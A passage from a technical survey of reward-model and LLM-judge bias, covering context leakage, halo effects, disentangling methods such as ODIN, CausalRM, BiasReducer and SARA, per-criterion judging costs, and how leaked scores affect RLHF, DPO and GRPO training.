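*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (ICLR 2026) criticises such methods for a different reason, because they handle only a single bias or only linear correlations. For example, if a model favours medium-length answers over both short and long ones, the linear correlation between length and score can be zero even though the score depends heavily on length.

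To address context leakage, the visual-quality score could be penalized for any correlation with text alignment rather than with length, but this would do harm on ordinary data. In the earlier examples, real visual quality v and alignment t correlate at 0.5, so even a perfect visual-quality score would be penalized. The score v − 0.5t would avoid the penalty but introduce a leak, because it rises by half a point whenever a new prompt lowers alignment by one. Computing the correlation over the same clips under several prompts avoids this problem, because each clip's v then stays fixed while t varies.

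### Why the heads need supervision

ODIN gives the length head its own training signal because the ranking loss alone can't separate length from quality. That loss depends only on the sum of the quality reward r_Q and the length reward r_L, so moving any amount from one to the other leaves it unchanged.

They cite a more general result from Locatello and colleagues (2018), who proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can reliably recover the separate factors behind a dataset from the data alone unless it builds in assumptions about the model and the data. This is because different sets of factors can produce exactly the same data. A representation is disentangled when each of its parts follows one underlying factor.

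Suppose that v and t are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. Define two new factors, their scaled sum and difference:

$$u_1 = \frac{v+t}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{v-t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. They can generate every clip that v and t can, with the same probability. An algorithm given only clips therefore has no basis for choosing one pair of factors over the other, and a representation that separates v from t necessarily mixes u₁ with u₂. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the problem remains even with infinitely many examples.

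The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since real data have structure that a well-chosen model may exploit. It also concerns learning without labels, while a multi-attribute reward model has labels for every attribute. But the model then learns the distinctions between attributes from those labels, and if they contain a halo effect, it learns the wrong distinctions. Prompt swaps provide supervision that doesn't depend on annotators, because the developer knows that only the prompt has changed.

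### Orthogonal weights and correlated scores

As the earlier two-input example showed, heads with weights at right angles can still give correlated scores when the numbers in the vector are correlated. The same can happen when those numbers are uncorrelated, as with these four clips:

| Clip | h₁ | h₂ | Visual quality, h₁ + h₂ | Text alignment, h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
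| B | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | −2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| D | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

The heads' weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal, yet the two scores correlate at 0.6. Both heads use h₁, which varies more than h₂ and so dominates both scores. In general, the covariance of two heads' scores is

$$\text{Cov}(s_1, s_2) = w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vector. Orthogonal weights guarantee uncorrelated scores only if every direction in the vector varies equally and independently, which a language model's vectors don't do.

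In ODIN, the transformer trains along with the heads, so it could learn to produce a vector that suits the orthogonal weights. However, the orthogonality penalty had little measured benefit, and most of the effect came from the length loss. Without the penalty, the quality head's accuracy was 83.3% when annotators chose the longer response and 44.8% when they chose the shorter one. With it, the figures were 82.4% and 45.4%.

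### An adversary inside the reward model

ODIN needs a measure of the unwanted attribute. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to do without one. Their model, CausalRM, maps the vector h to a "causal" part z_c of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part z_n of 512 numbers. The reward head sees only z_c. An adversarial head tries to predict the annotators' preferences from z_n, and the rest of the model learns to make it fail. The full objective is

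$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{c} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{n} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss, the two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold, and L_rec penalizes the model if the two parts together can't reconstruct h. L_adv is the adversary's prediction error. The adversary is trained to reduce this error, while a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the rest of the model, so the rest of the model learns to increase the error.

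Training uses only ordinary preference labels. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, making it a misleading sign of quality. They then added it to 30% of all test answers. Compared with training on clean data, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. On mathematics problems, CausalRM's average reward hardly varied with answer length. Its standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.13 without the adversary.

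It is unclear why this works as well as it does. The adversary pushes information that predicts preferences out of z_n, but nothing directly pushes misleading information out of z_c. If a feature such as the added phrase predicts the labels, the model can lower its loss by keeping that feature in z_c, where the reward head can use it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally guarantee that the parts match the true causes of human preferences, and say that identifying those causes would generally take stronger assumptions or extra supervision, such as data from interventions. Halo in the labels is a hard case for the method because alignment then helps predict the visual-quality labels, so it would probably end up in z_c.

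For context leakage, it would be better to train an adversary to predict the prompt from the part of the vector that feeds the visual-quality head. With ordinary data, the adversary could infer the prompt from the dog in the clip, and training would then remove information about the dog. Shuffling the prompts among the clips prevents this, because the clip no longer reveals which prompt came with it. The adversary would also need the clip as input. Otherwise it might miss interaction leakage, such as a higher score for any clip that matches its prompt, because a high score alone doesn't reveal the prompt.

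### Penalizing the change itself

An adversary is a roundabout way to enforce a condition that a developer can write down exactly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, define a reward as counterfactually invariant to a factor Z if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'$$

where T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been if Z had the value z. They use length as an example of Z. If Z is the prompt and the response stays fixed, the definition becomes the condition for context independence from the start of this discussion.

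For length, nobody observes the counterfactual, since a longer version of the same answer differs in other ways too. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method in *Beyond Reward Hacking* therefore penalizes a statistical distance between distributions. For prompts, the counterfactual is easy to produce by running the model again with another prompt. The training loss can then include the leak itself:

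$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \mu\,\big(s_k(x,y) - s_k(x',y)\big)^2$$

The earlier head with two inputs, a noisy measure of visual quality and an exact measure of alignment, shows what to expect, both with clean labels and when annotators add a fifth of alignment to their ratings. If alignment under the swapped prompt is independent of the original and varies as much, the penalty changes the weight on alignment as follows:

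| Penalty strength μ | Clean labels | Labels with halo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The penalty works against both sources of leakage and needs no extra labels, only a second pass through the model for each example. But it covers only the kinds of prompt that the developer swaps in, so training on random prompts might leave a leak for prompts that nearly match the clip. A model can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its visual-quality scores, so a developer should compare the remaining leak with the spread of the scores. Like blinding, the penalty doesn't remove a bias that halo has attached to the clip's appearance.

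### Editing a trained head

When a reward model already exists, a developer may prefer to change only its final layer. *BiasReducer*, from September 2026, does this for seven attributes of responses, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, first train a small encoder to represent each attribute as one number, z_a. The supervision comes from measured differences between responses, such as word counts, and from rewrites that change one attribute on purpose. They then compute the direction C_a in which the reward model's vector varies with the attribute, and subtract part of that direction from the head's weights w:

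$$C_a = \text{Cov}(h, z_a), \qquad w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

With λ = 1, the edited score has zero covariance with the attribute on the data used to compute C_a. This corrects the flaw in the orthogonality penalty, because C_a accounts for how the vector varies. Covariance directions raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on three benchmarks, while directions taken from the encoder's matching decoder raised it by at most 0.6.

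BiasReducer chooses λ separately for each attribute, taking the value that changes the scores most without costing too much accuracy on validation data. For a new dataset, it selects the attributes that influence the scores most, which requires responses but no preference labels. With several edits combined, average accuracy across five reward models changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained with RRM | Edited |
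|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The RRM method retrains the reward model on added examples designed to break misleading patterns. On JudgeBiasBench, it beat the edits for two of the five models. The edited models scored 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of human preferences that conflict with stylistic cues. That is a large improvement, but about the same as guessing.

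Fein and colleagues use an even simpler edit, which helps show where such methods stop working. They write pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure", and average the differences between the paired vectors to get a direction. For a linear head, removing that direction from every vector has the same effect as removing it from the weights. They tried this on five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2.

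The edit reduced biases related to an answer's length, expressions of uncertainty and position in a list. Before the edit, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer sounded unsure. Several newer models penalized long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for an earlier preference for them, and the edit reduced this bias too. With all the edits applied together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

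To test for sycophancy, the researchers took questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. The researchers also thought that a preference for the writing style of particular language models was too entangled with useful information to remove with a simple edit.

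The sycophancy result is the most relevant to context leakage, because the user's suggestion changes the content of the prompt while the answer stays fixed. Length and hedging can be seen in the response alone. Position bias can also change an answer's score, but reordering the options changes only how the question is presented. BiasReducer reduced sycophancy in the models trained on its rewards, but its supervision came from rewritten responses, so it may have removed a preference for flattering phrases rather than the effect of a suggestion in the prompt.

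A visual-quality head might still be easier to repair than an overall reward, because its score should never depend on whether the clip matches the prompt. An overall reward has to favor agreement when the user is right. Removing the direction for alignment would make the visual-quality head less accurate only if that direction also carries information about the picture. The overlap between different senses of "good" in some language models suggests that it might.

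The data used to find the direction matter as much as the formula. BiasReducer computes C_a from ordinary responses, where attributes correlate for legitimate reasons. Applied to the two-input head with clean labels, the two approaches give very different results:

| Direction to remove | Weights after the edit | Visual score when alignment drops by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 0.20 | Falls by 0.20 |
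| Covariance with alignment over ordinary clips | 0.40, −0.20 | Rises by 0.20 |
| Average change when the same clips get other prompts | 0.60, 0 | Stays the same |

The edit based on ordinary clips reverses the leak instead of removing it. The edit based on prompt swaps removes it completely, but only because all the swaps in this example move the vector along a single line. In a real model, different prompts may move the vector in many directions, and removing all of them could leave little information for the head to use.

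### Scores that ignore the prompt

Some methods that separate prompt from response were designed to fix the opposite problem, in which a score barely depends on the context when it should. They matter here because a multi-attribute model has a text-alignment head, whose score must depend heavily on the prompt, and a visual-quality head, whose score should not depend on it.

Mao and colleagues, who found reward models whose preferences barely changed with unrelated prompts, split the gap between two responses' rewards into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. As noted earlier, they reject a simple average over prompts because one enormous gap can dominate it. Their prompt-free gap d is instead the number that satisfies

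$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - d\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where Δr is the reward gap under prompt x. After subtracting d, the model on average prefers neither response until it knows the prompt. The left side falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search finds the answer without training another model. For their example of a response that leads by a million points on one prompt in a thousand, d is about −1. The logistic function limits the influence of the freak prompt, and the other response wins, as it should. For the two videos in the earlier worked example, whose gaps were 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, d is 0.4, the same as the average.

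The expectation gives more weight to prompts that were likely to produce the two responses, so d depends more on plausible prompts than on absurd ones. The method updates the model on comparisons with a small or negative prompt-free gap and returns the rest to the pool for later. It needs only the usual preference labels. With a model based on Llama 3 8B, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72% to 82%.

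A more direct test added a line to some prompts asking for the shortest or longest possible response, and reversed the preferred answer to match. A reward model can learn from such data only if it uses the prompt. Ordinary training on the mixture scored 46.4% on RewardBench. The new method scored 51.6%, close to the 52.0% from training without the added examples. The method's main limitation is its assumption that the two parts of the reward add up. Mao and colleagues consider the split too inexact to use the prompt-related part directly as a reward.

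A visual-quality head should keep the prompt-free part. A developer could compute d for two clips and use it in place of the raw gap, which would remove the influence of the prompt they came with. But this takes many runs for each comparison, and gaps computed pair by pair may be inconsistent, so A's lead over B plus B's lead over C may not equal A's lead over C. Nobody appears to have tried this substitution. The training method itself would be wrong for this head because it favours examples that teach the model to rely on the prompt.

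The causal decomposition by Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, starts from the idea that a good answer should reveal the question. They train a linear decoder to rebuild a prompt's internal vector from the response, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Features that vary among the four responses, such as length or flattery, don't help the decoder, so it learns to rely on what they share. Its squared error e(x,y) is low when the response fits the prompt. With the decoder frozen, they train the reward model on

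$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k\,\big[e(x,y_w) - e(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose ordinary training would give the preferred response a lead of 1.0. If that response also fits the prompt better, so that the added term is −0.5, the reward model must learn a lead of 1.5 to reach the same loss. If it fits worse and the term is +0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough. The trained reward therefore tends to be higher for responses that fit the prompt.

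To check this, Lu and colleagues lengthened answers in two ways, one faithful to the question and one that drifted slightly off topic. On helpfulness prompts, an ordinary reward model based on Gemma 2 9B scored the faithful version higher only 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, while the new model scored it higher 64.2% of the time. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. On safety questions, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, and by more in a smaller model, because a refusal fits a harmful request poorly. The researchers had already turned off the added term for the most extreme cases, about 7% of the training data. They also warn that the method may reward answers that are on topic but wrong.

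Reversing the sign of the added term would turn this into a tool against leakage. Suppose that a developer has estimated the annotators' halo *a* by comparing labels made with and without the prompt, as described earlier. The visual-quality head could then train on

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(s_v(x,y_w) - s_v(x,y_l) + a\,\big[t(x,y_w) - t(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

where t is a separate measure of text alignment. The added term accounts for the part of each choice that came from alignment, so the head no longer needs to learn it. Take the earlier pair in which one clip is better by 0.3 in visual quality and the other by 2 in alignment, with a = 0.2. Annotators choose the first clip 48% of the time, and the loss is lowest when the head gives it a lead of 0.3, which is correct. ODIN's length head plays the same role in its ranking loss, except that training decides how much of each choice to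 attribute to length. The correction is only as good as the estimate of *a* and the measure of alignment, and it removes only the leakage that comes from the labels. A head that uses alignment as a clue to real visual quality would go on doing so, and would still need the penalty on prompt swaps.

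## Scoring one criterion per call, and training judges to match it

With an LLM judge, a developer can keep the criteria apart by using one call for each, and can keep the context out of a score by omitting the prompt from that call. Either protection is possible without the other:

| Arrangement | Can other criteria affect the fluency score? | Can the prompt affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| One call for all criteria | Yes | Yes |
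| One call per criterion, prompt included | No | Yes |
| Two calls: context-independent criteria without the prompt, and the rest with it | Yes, but only other context-independent ones | No |
| One call per criterion, prompt withheld for fluency | No | No |

The second row describes a common practice. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework that sends each criterion in its own call to reduce halo effects. Each call normally includes the prompt as well as the output, so separating the criteria removes criterion interference but not context leakage. Some of the halo effect can also remain, as in Sunkavalli's test, where separate calls only halved it.

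### The cost of separate calls

Suppose a developer wants to score 1,000 chatbot answers on ten criteria, four of them context-independent. Each call contains 1,600 tokens of fixed instructions, a 1,000-token prompt, a 500-token answer and 100 tokens per criterion. The judge writes 115 tokens per criterion in a joint call and 170 in a separate one, roughly what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Luna's prices in that study were $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Input that repeats the opening of an earlier call costs only $0.02 per million, because the provider has cached it. If the provider caches the fixed instructions, the costs are:

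| Arrangement | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One call for all criteria | 1,000 | $1.91 |
| Two calls, one without the prompt | 2,000 | $2.04 |
| One call per criterion, prompt always included | 10,000 | $5.56 |
| One call per criterion, prompt withheld from four | 10,000 | $4.76 |
| The same, with the prompt and answer cached too | 10,000 | $3.14 |

Making ten times as many calls costs about three times as much. Withholding the prompt saves money because it shortens the judge's input. The arrangement in the last row requires the developer to put the answer before the criterion, so that calls about the same answer begin with the same text, and to let the first of those calls finish before starting the others. The two-call arrangement costs only 7% more than a single call and already keeps the prompt from affecting the four context-independent scores.

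For 1,000 answers, these cost differences hardly matter. Scoring a million answers in a training run would cost about $3,650 more with separate calls than with joint ones, and the difference would be larger with a more expensive judge. When the study used separate calls, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 11 times as much as Luna.

The measured increases were smaller than in this example because the study's 1,021 outputs had 4.9 criteria each on average. Separate calls multiplied the number of requests by 4.9 but the cost by only 1.82 for Luna, 1.79 for Gemini and 1.23 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Output tokens made up more than half of every bill, and a judge writes a verdict and an explanation for each criterion either way. Luna's cache almost never covered the judged text because the software put the criterion before it. DeepSeek's ratio was low partly because the companies hosting the model changed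 between the two runs. At DeepSeek's own list prices, it would have been 1.56.

### Testing for criterion interference

Joint scoring would be a free saving if every verdict came out the same as in a separate call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, an August 2026 paper from Peking University and Tencent, turns this into a formal condition. If s_r(x,y,R) is the verdict on criterion r when the judge receives the rubric R, then

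$$s_r(x,y,R) = s_r(x,y,R') \quad \text{for all rubrics } R \text{ and } R' \text{ that contain } r.$$

The definition of context independence has the same form, but it varies the context instead of the rubric. A judge can therefore satisfy one condition and violate the other. For example, a judge that takes a point off fluency for every off-topic answer, regardless of the other criteria in the call, shows context leakage but no criterion interference.

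The researchers test the condition in four ways. Expansion compares the verdict on a criterion judged in its own call with the verdict on it in the full rubric. Subsetting compares the verdicts on a small group of criteria with the verdicts on the same criteria in a larger group. Reordering shuffles the list, and noise injection adds criteria written for unrelated conversations, which the judge should ignore.

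In the expansion test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no checklists, Qwen3-32B's joint verdicts all matched its separate ones in only 36% of conversations, although repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time. These figures are hard to compare because conversations had up to ten criteria, and a single changed verdict breaks the match for the whole conversation. Counted individually, 88.7% of the verdicts matched, and ten independent verdicts with that match rate would all match only 30% of the time. If the 98% also counts individual verdicts, as the paper's definition of agreement suggests, about one verdict in nine changed between separate and joint scoring, compared with at most one in fifty between reruns. That is still clear evidence of interference. The test set has only about 50 conversations, so the 36% could plausibly be anything from 23% to 49% in a larger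 sample.

Interference grew with the number of criteria on ResearchQA but hardly at all on HealthBench. On ResearchQA, where judges score answers to scientific questions on a five-level scale, Qwen3-32B's joint scores differed from its separate ones by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, its joint and separate verdicts agreed 89.5% of the time with two criteria and 88.4% with eight. Adding just one other criterion caused nearly all of the disagreement on HealthBench, so splitting a long yes-or-no checklist into shorter ones might not help much.

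The other tests also changed many verdicts. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-14B's verdicts all stayed the same after a reordering for only 26% of answers, and Qwen3-32B's all stayed the same with the irrelevant criteria for only 20%.

A total score can hide these changes. In one example, Qwen3-14B judged an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. In separate calls, it gave the answer 3 for comprehension, 3 for factual support and 4 for readability. In a joint call, it gave 4, 2 and 4. The total is 10 both times, but a developer checking factual support would see a 3 from the separate call and a 2 from the joint one.

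### Using separate judgments as training targets

The same paper proposes a training method called SARA, or self-anchored rubric alignment, which teaches a judge to score jointly as it would separately. It needs no human labels, because the targets come from the judge itself. Each training step works as follows:

1. The judge writes a joint evaluation, with a short analysis and a verdict for each criterion. The software shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones.
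2. The software divides the text into one analysis per criterion and sets aside the verdicts and formatting.
3. A second copy of the judge, called the teacher, reads each analysis with only that criterion in its instructions. It computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. Training moves the judge's own probabilities, computed with the whole rubric in view, towards the teacher's.
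4. For the verdicts and formatting, the teacher also receives the whole rubric, and training keeps the judge close to it. Without this step, the judge soon lost the ability to write a properly structured evaluation.
5. The teacher's weights φ move slightly towards the judge's updated weights θ:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.999\,\phi + 0.001\,\theta$$

The slow update gives the judge a stable target. If the teacher changed as fast as the judge, the judge could end up training on its own temporary errors.

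In the business ethics example, the judge wrote in its joint analysis that the answer "does not provide any factual evidence", while in its separate analysis it accepted the idea as accurate but noted the missing citation. The teacher sees only the factual criterion, so it should give the harsher wording a lower probability, and training then makes that wording less likely in joint evaluations too. The trained judge gave the answer 3 for factual support in the joint call, the same score as in a separate call. The method corrects the reasoning before each verdict and relies on that reasoning to change the verdict, rather than training on the separate verdicts directly.

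The table shows how often all the joint verdicts on an output matched the separate ones, before and after training. In FLASK, the third dataset, answers to general instructions are rated on three skills.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
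| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

Qwen3-32B did not improve on HealthBench, and its agreement on individual verdicts fell from 88.7% to 88.1%. SARA's developers suggest that it had little room to improve and that yes-or-no verdicts give a weaker training signal than scores. But Qwen3-14B began at 87.4% on the same verdicts and reached 90.3%, so this explanation is incomplete. With so few test conversations, chance could also explain the difference.

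Plain fine-tuning, a simpler method, worked about as well. The researchers collected Qwen3-14B's separate evaluations on ResearchQA, joined them into joint evaluations and fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. All verdicts then matched for 54% of answers, compared with 52% for SARA. SARA had the advantage of changing the judge less. In separate calls, 92.5% of its verdicts stayed the same after training, compared with 89.2% for plain fine-tuning. SARA also stayed closer to the original joint verdicts, but those were affected by interference, so this is not necessarily an advantage.

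Training also reduced the savings from joint scoring, because the trained judges wrote 51% to 70% more tokens per evaluation on HealthBench. In the earlier cost example, 50% more output would raise the price of joint scoring from $1.91 to $2.60. The method also helped much less when Qwen3-14B reasoned in a separate thinking block before answering, raising full matches on ResearchQA only from 22% to 29%. The software could not cleanly divide this free-form reasoning by criterion. This is a serious limitation because many current judges reason this way.

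SARA does not address context leakage, because the teacher always receives the conversation. A developer could instead give the teacher only the output when the criterion doesn't depend on context. If the joint analysis of fluency then included a comment that the answer was off topic, the teacher would give that comment a low probability, and training would discourage it. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a prompt-swap test would show whether it worked.

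### Consistency and accuracy

A judge that agrees perfectly with its own separate verdicts can still be wrong, because the separate verdicts may be wrong. On HealthBench, SARA's developers compared the judges' verdicts with those of GPT-4.1:

| Judge | Separate, before training | Joint, before training | Joint, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
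| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Before training, two of the four judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often in joint calls than in separate ones. For Qwen3-8B, training then lowered agreement in joint calls to about the level of separate calls. Most of the differences are small enough to be noise, and GPT-4.1 is a language model that also makes errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared separate and joint scoring against human labels. It tested Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek on nine sets of material, including chemistry answers, essays by English learners and chatbot replies, which gave 27 comparisons. Joint scoring was significantly more accurate in two and significantly less accurate in two. In 16 others, the two methods were within five points of each other, and the remaining seven were inconclusive.

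Both gains from joint scoring were on the learners' essays, and were the only differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Luna's accuracy there rose from 14.1% to 20.0%, and Gemini's rose by a similar amount. Both judges were far too harsh on the essays, and joint scoring made them less harsh. Luna's scores were on average 1.28 levels too low in separate calls and 1.05 too low in joint ones. But joint scoring also lowered Luna's accuracy on cohesion from 44.6% to 32.6%.

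Individual verdicts still changed often. Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of criteria when it scored them jointly rather than separately, Gemini on 11.6% and DeepSeek on 22.6%. Repeating the same joint calls on a sample changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts. Most of the difference probably comes from criterion interference, although the instructions also differed and the two sets of runs were eight days apart. Interference seems to persist in 2026 models, but it corrects verdicts about as often as it spoils them, so it can't be detected from average accuracy.

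*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage for separate calls. Its judges decided whether answers met individual requirements of an instruction. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the requirements that answers met and those they missed.

| Judge | Separate calls | Joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | 77.4% | 69.9% |
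| Qwen2.5-32B, without reasoning | 69.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4.1, with reasoning | 82.2% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 75.5% | 63.4% |

These judges are older than those in the decision-model study, but how Pan and colleagues built the benchmark probably matters more. They first had four models judge each full checklist in one call, and discarded every requirement on which all four agreed. They then had the models judge the remaining requirements separately, and used the unanimous verdicts as the correct answers for the easier part of the benchmark. The test therefore contains only requirements on which the models disagreed when scoring jointly, and many of its labels come from separate scoring. Human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample of the labels, so the advantage of separate scoring may be real, but its size is weak evidence about ordinary checklists.

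*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests decision models, which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They may make the choice between scoring criteria separately and scoring them together less important. TypeSafe's Jev differed significantly in accuracy from LLM judges scoring one criterion per call in only 8 of 27 comparisons, and was more accurate in four of those. The LLM judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev across both ways of scoring. Jev normally receives all the criteria in one request, and the study did not test whether they affect one another's answers. But at $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, 10,000 separate requests of 1,600 tokens each would cost only about 67 cents.

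### Criteria that depend on one another

Separate calls suit rubrics whose criteria don't overlap. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric as divided into "mutually independent units", but many real rubrics don't meet this definition. A single factual error can make an answer less accurate, less complete and less useful, and a judge that sees all three criteria can avoid penalizing the error three times. SARA's developers acknowledge that related criteria may provide helpful context, and that their method can't distinguish this from harmful interference.

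Some criteria also apply only under a condition. For example, an instruction might ask for an apology if the customer is complaining and a summary otherwise. *RubricEval* includes such instructions, and separate calls were still about six points more accurate on them when the judges reasoned first. The judge received the full instruction in every call, so it could determine which condition applied without seeing the other criteria. The benchmark's bias towards separate scoring affects this result too. If a criterion makes no sense by itself, the developer can score it in the same call as the criterion it depends on.

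Dependence between criteria never justifies scoring a context-independent criterion together with a context-dependent one. If the right fluency score depended on how relevant the answer was, it would change with the prompt, and fluency would not be context-independent. Criteria that depend on one another are therefore either all context-independent or all context-dependent, so the two-call arrangement can score them in the same call without showing the judge the prompt when it scores fluency.

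## What leakage does to a model trained on the scores

When a developer trains a model on leaking scores, the model also learns the leak. The effect depends on how the training method compares outputs. Offset leakage, b(x), cancels out when training compares outputs for the same prompt, but interaction leakage, c(x,y), does not.

### Where the offset cancels

The usual goal of RLHF is a high average reward, with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the original model, p_ref. The model that best meets this goal generates output y with probability

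$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Liu and colleagues derive VideoReward's training methods from this formula. Adding b(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the best model stays the same. The interaction does change the best model. With β = 0.5, a leak that favours one clip over another by 0.3 points multiplies the odds of generating that clip rather than the other by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

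Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. For a language model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

When a model is trained directly on preference pairs, the loss doesn't include the reward. If a reward model labels the pairs, its scores matter only because they determine which output wins. An offset shifts both scores equally, so it can't change the winner. An interaction shifts them by different amounts and matters only when it reverses the winner. A reversal caused by a tiny leak counts as much as one caused by a large leak.

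Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates a group of G outputs for each prompt, scores them all, and computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{R(x,y_i) - \text{mean}_j\, R(x,y_j)}{\text{std}_j\, R(x,y_j)}$$

GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If leaked context shifts every score for a prompt x by the same amount, b(x), the mean shifts by b(x) too, so the subtraction removes it. The standard deviation doesn't change. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for example, the judge reads a reference passage that the model in training never receives. The judge uses the same passage for every answer to a task, so GRPO cancels any effect of the passage that raises or lowers all their scores equally.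 A fluency score that drops only for answers contradicting the passage would still affect training.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a leak. Suppose four clips for one prompt all have a real visual quality of 4.0, their text alignment is 4, 3, 3 and 2, and a fifth of alignment leaks into the visual-quality score. The scores are then 4.8, 4.6, 4.6 and 4.4, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A clean score would give no signal, because the clips have the same visual quality. A leak a tenth as large would produce the same advantages.

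The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* describes a change that limits this. Meituan's team noticed that when a group's scores have a small spread, errors in the reward model make up more of that spread, so the advantages are unreliable. They therefore divide by the largest standard deviation among all the prompts' groups. If the largest is 0.8, the advantages in the example shrink to +0.25 and −0.25.

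The offset b(x) has no effect during generation either. Liu and colleagues can steer a video model without retraining it by nudging the unfinished video at each step in the direction that raises the reward fastest. Since b(x) doesn't depend on the video, its gradient with respect to the video is zero.

### Where it doesn't

Reward-weighted regression, another method that Liu and colleagues tried, weights every training clip by e^r. An offset of 0.5 in a prompt's rewards multiplies the weights of all its clips by 1.65. A perfectly flexible model would still learn the same videos for each prompt, because the relative weights within a prompt don't change. A real model shares its parameters among prompts, so it would fit the prompts with larger weights more closely and the others less closely.

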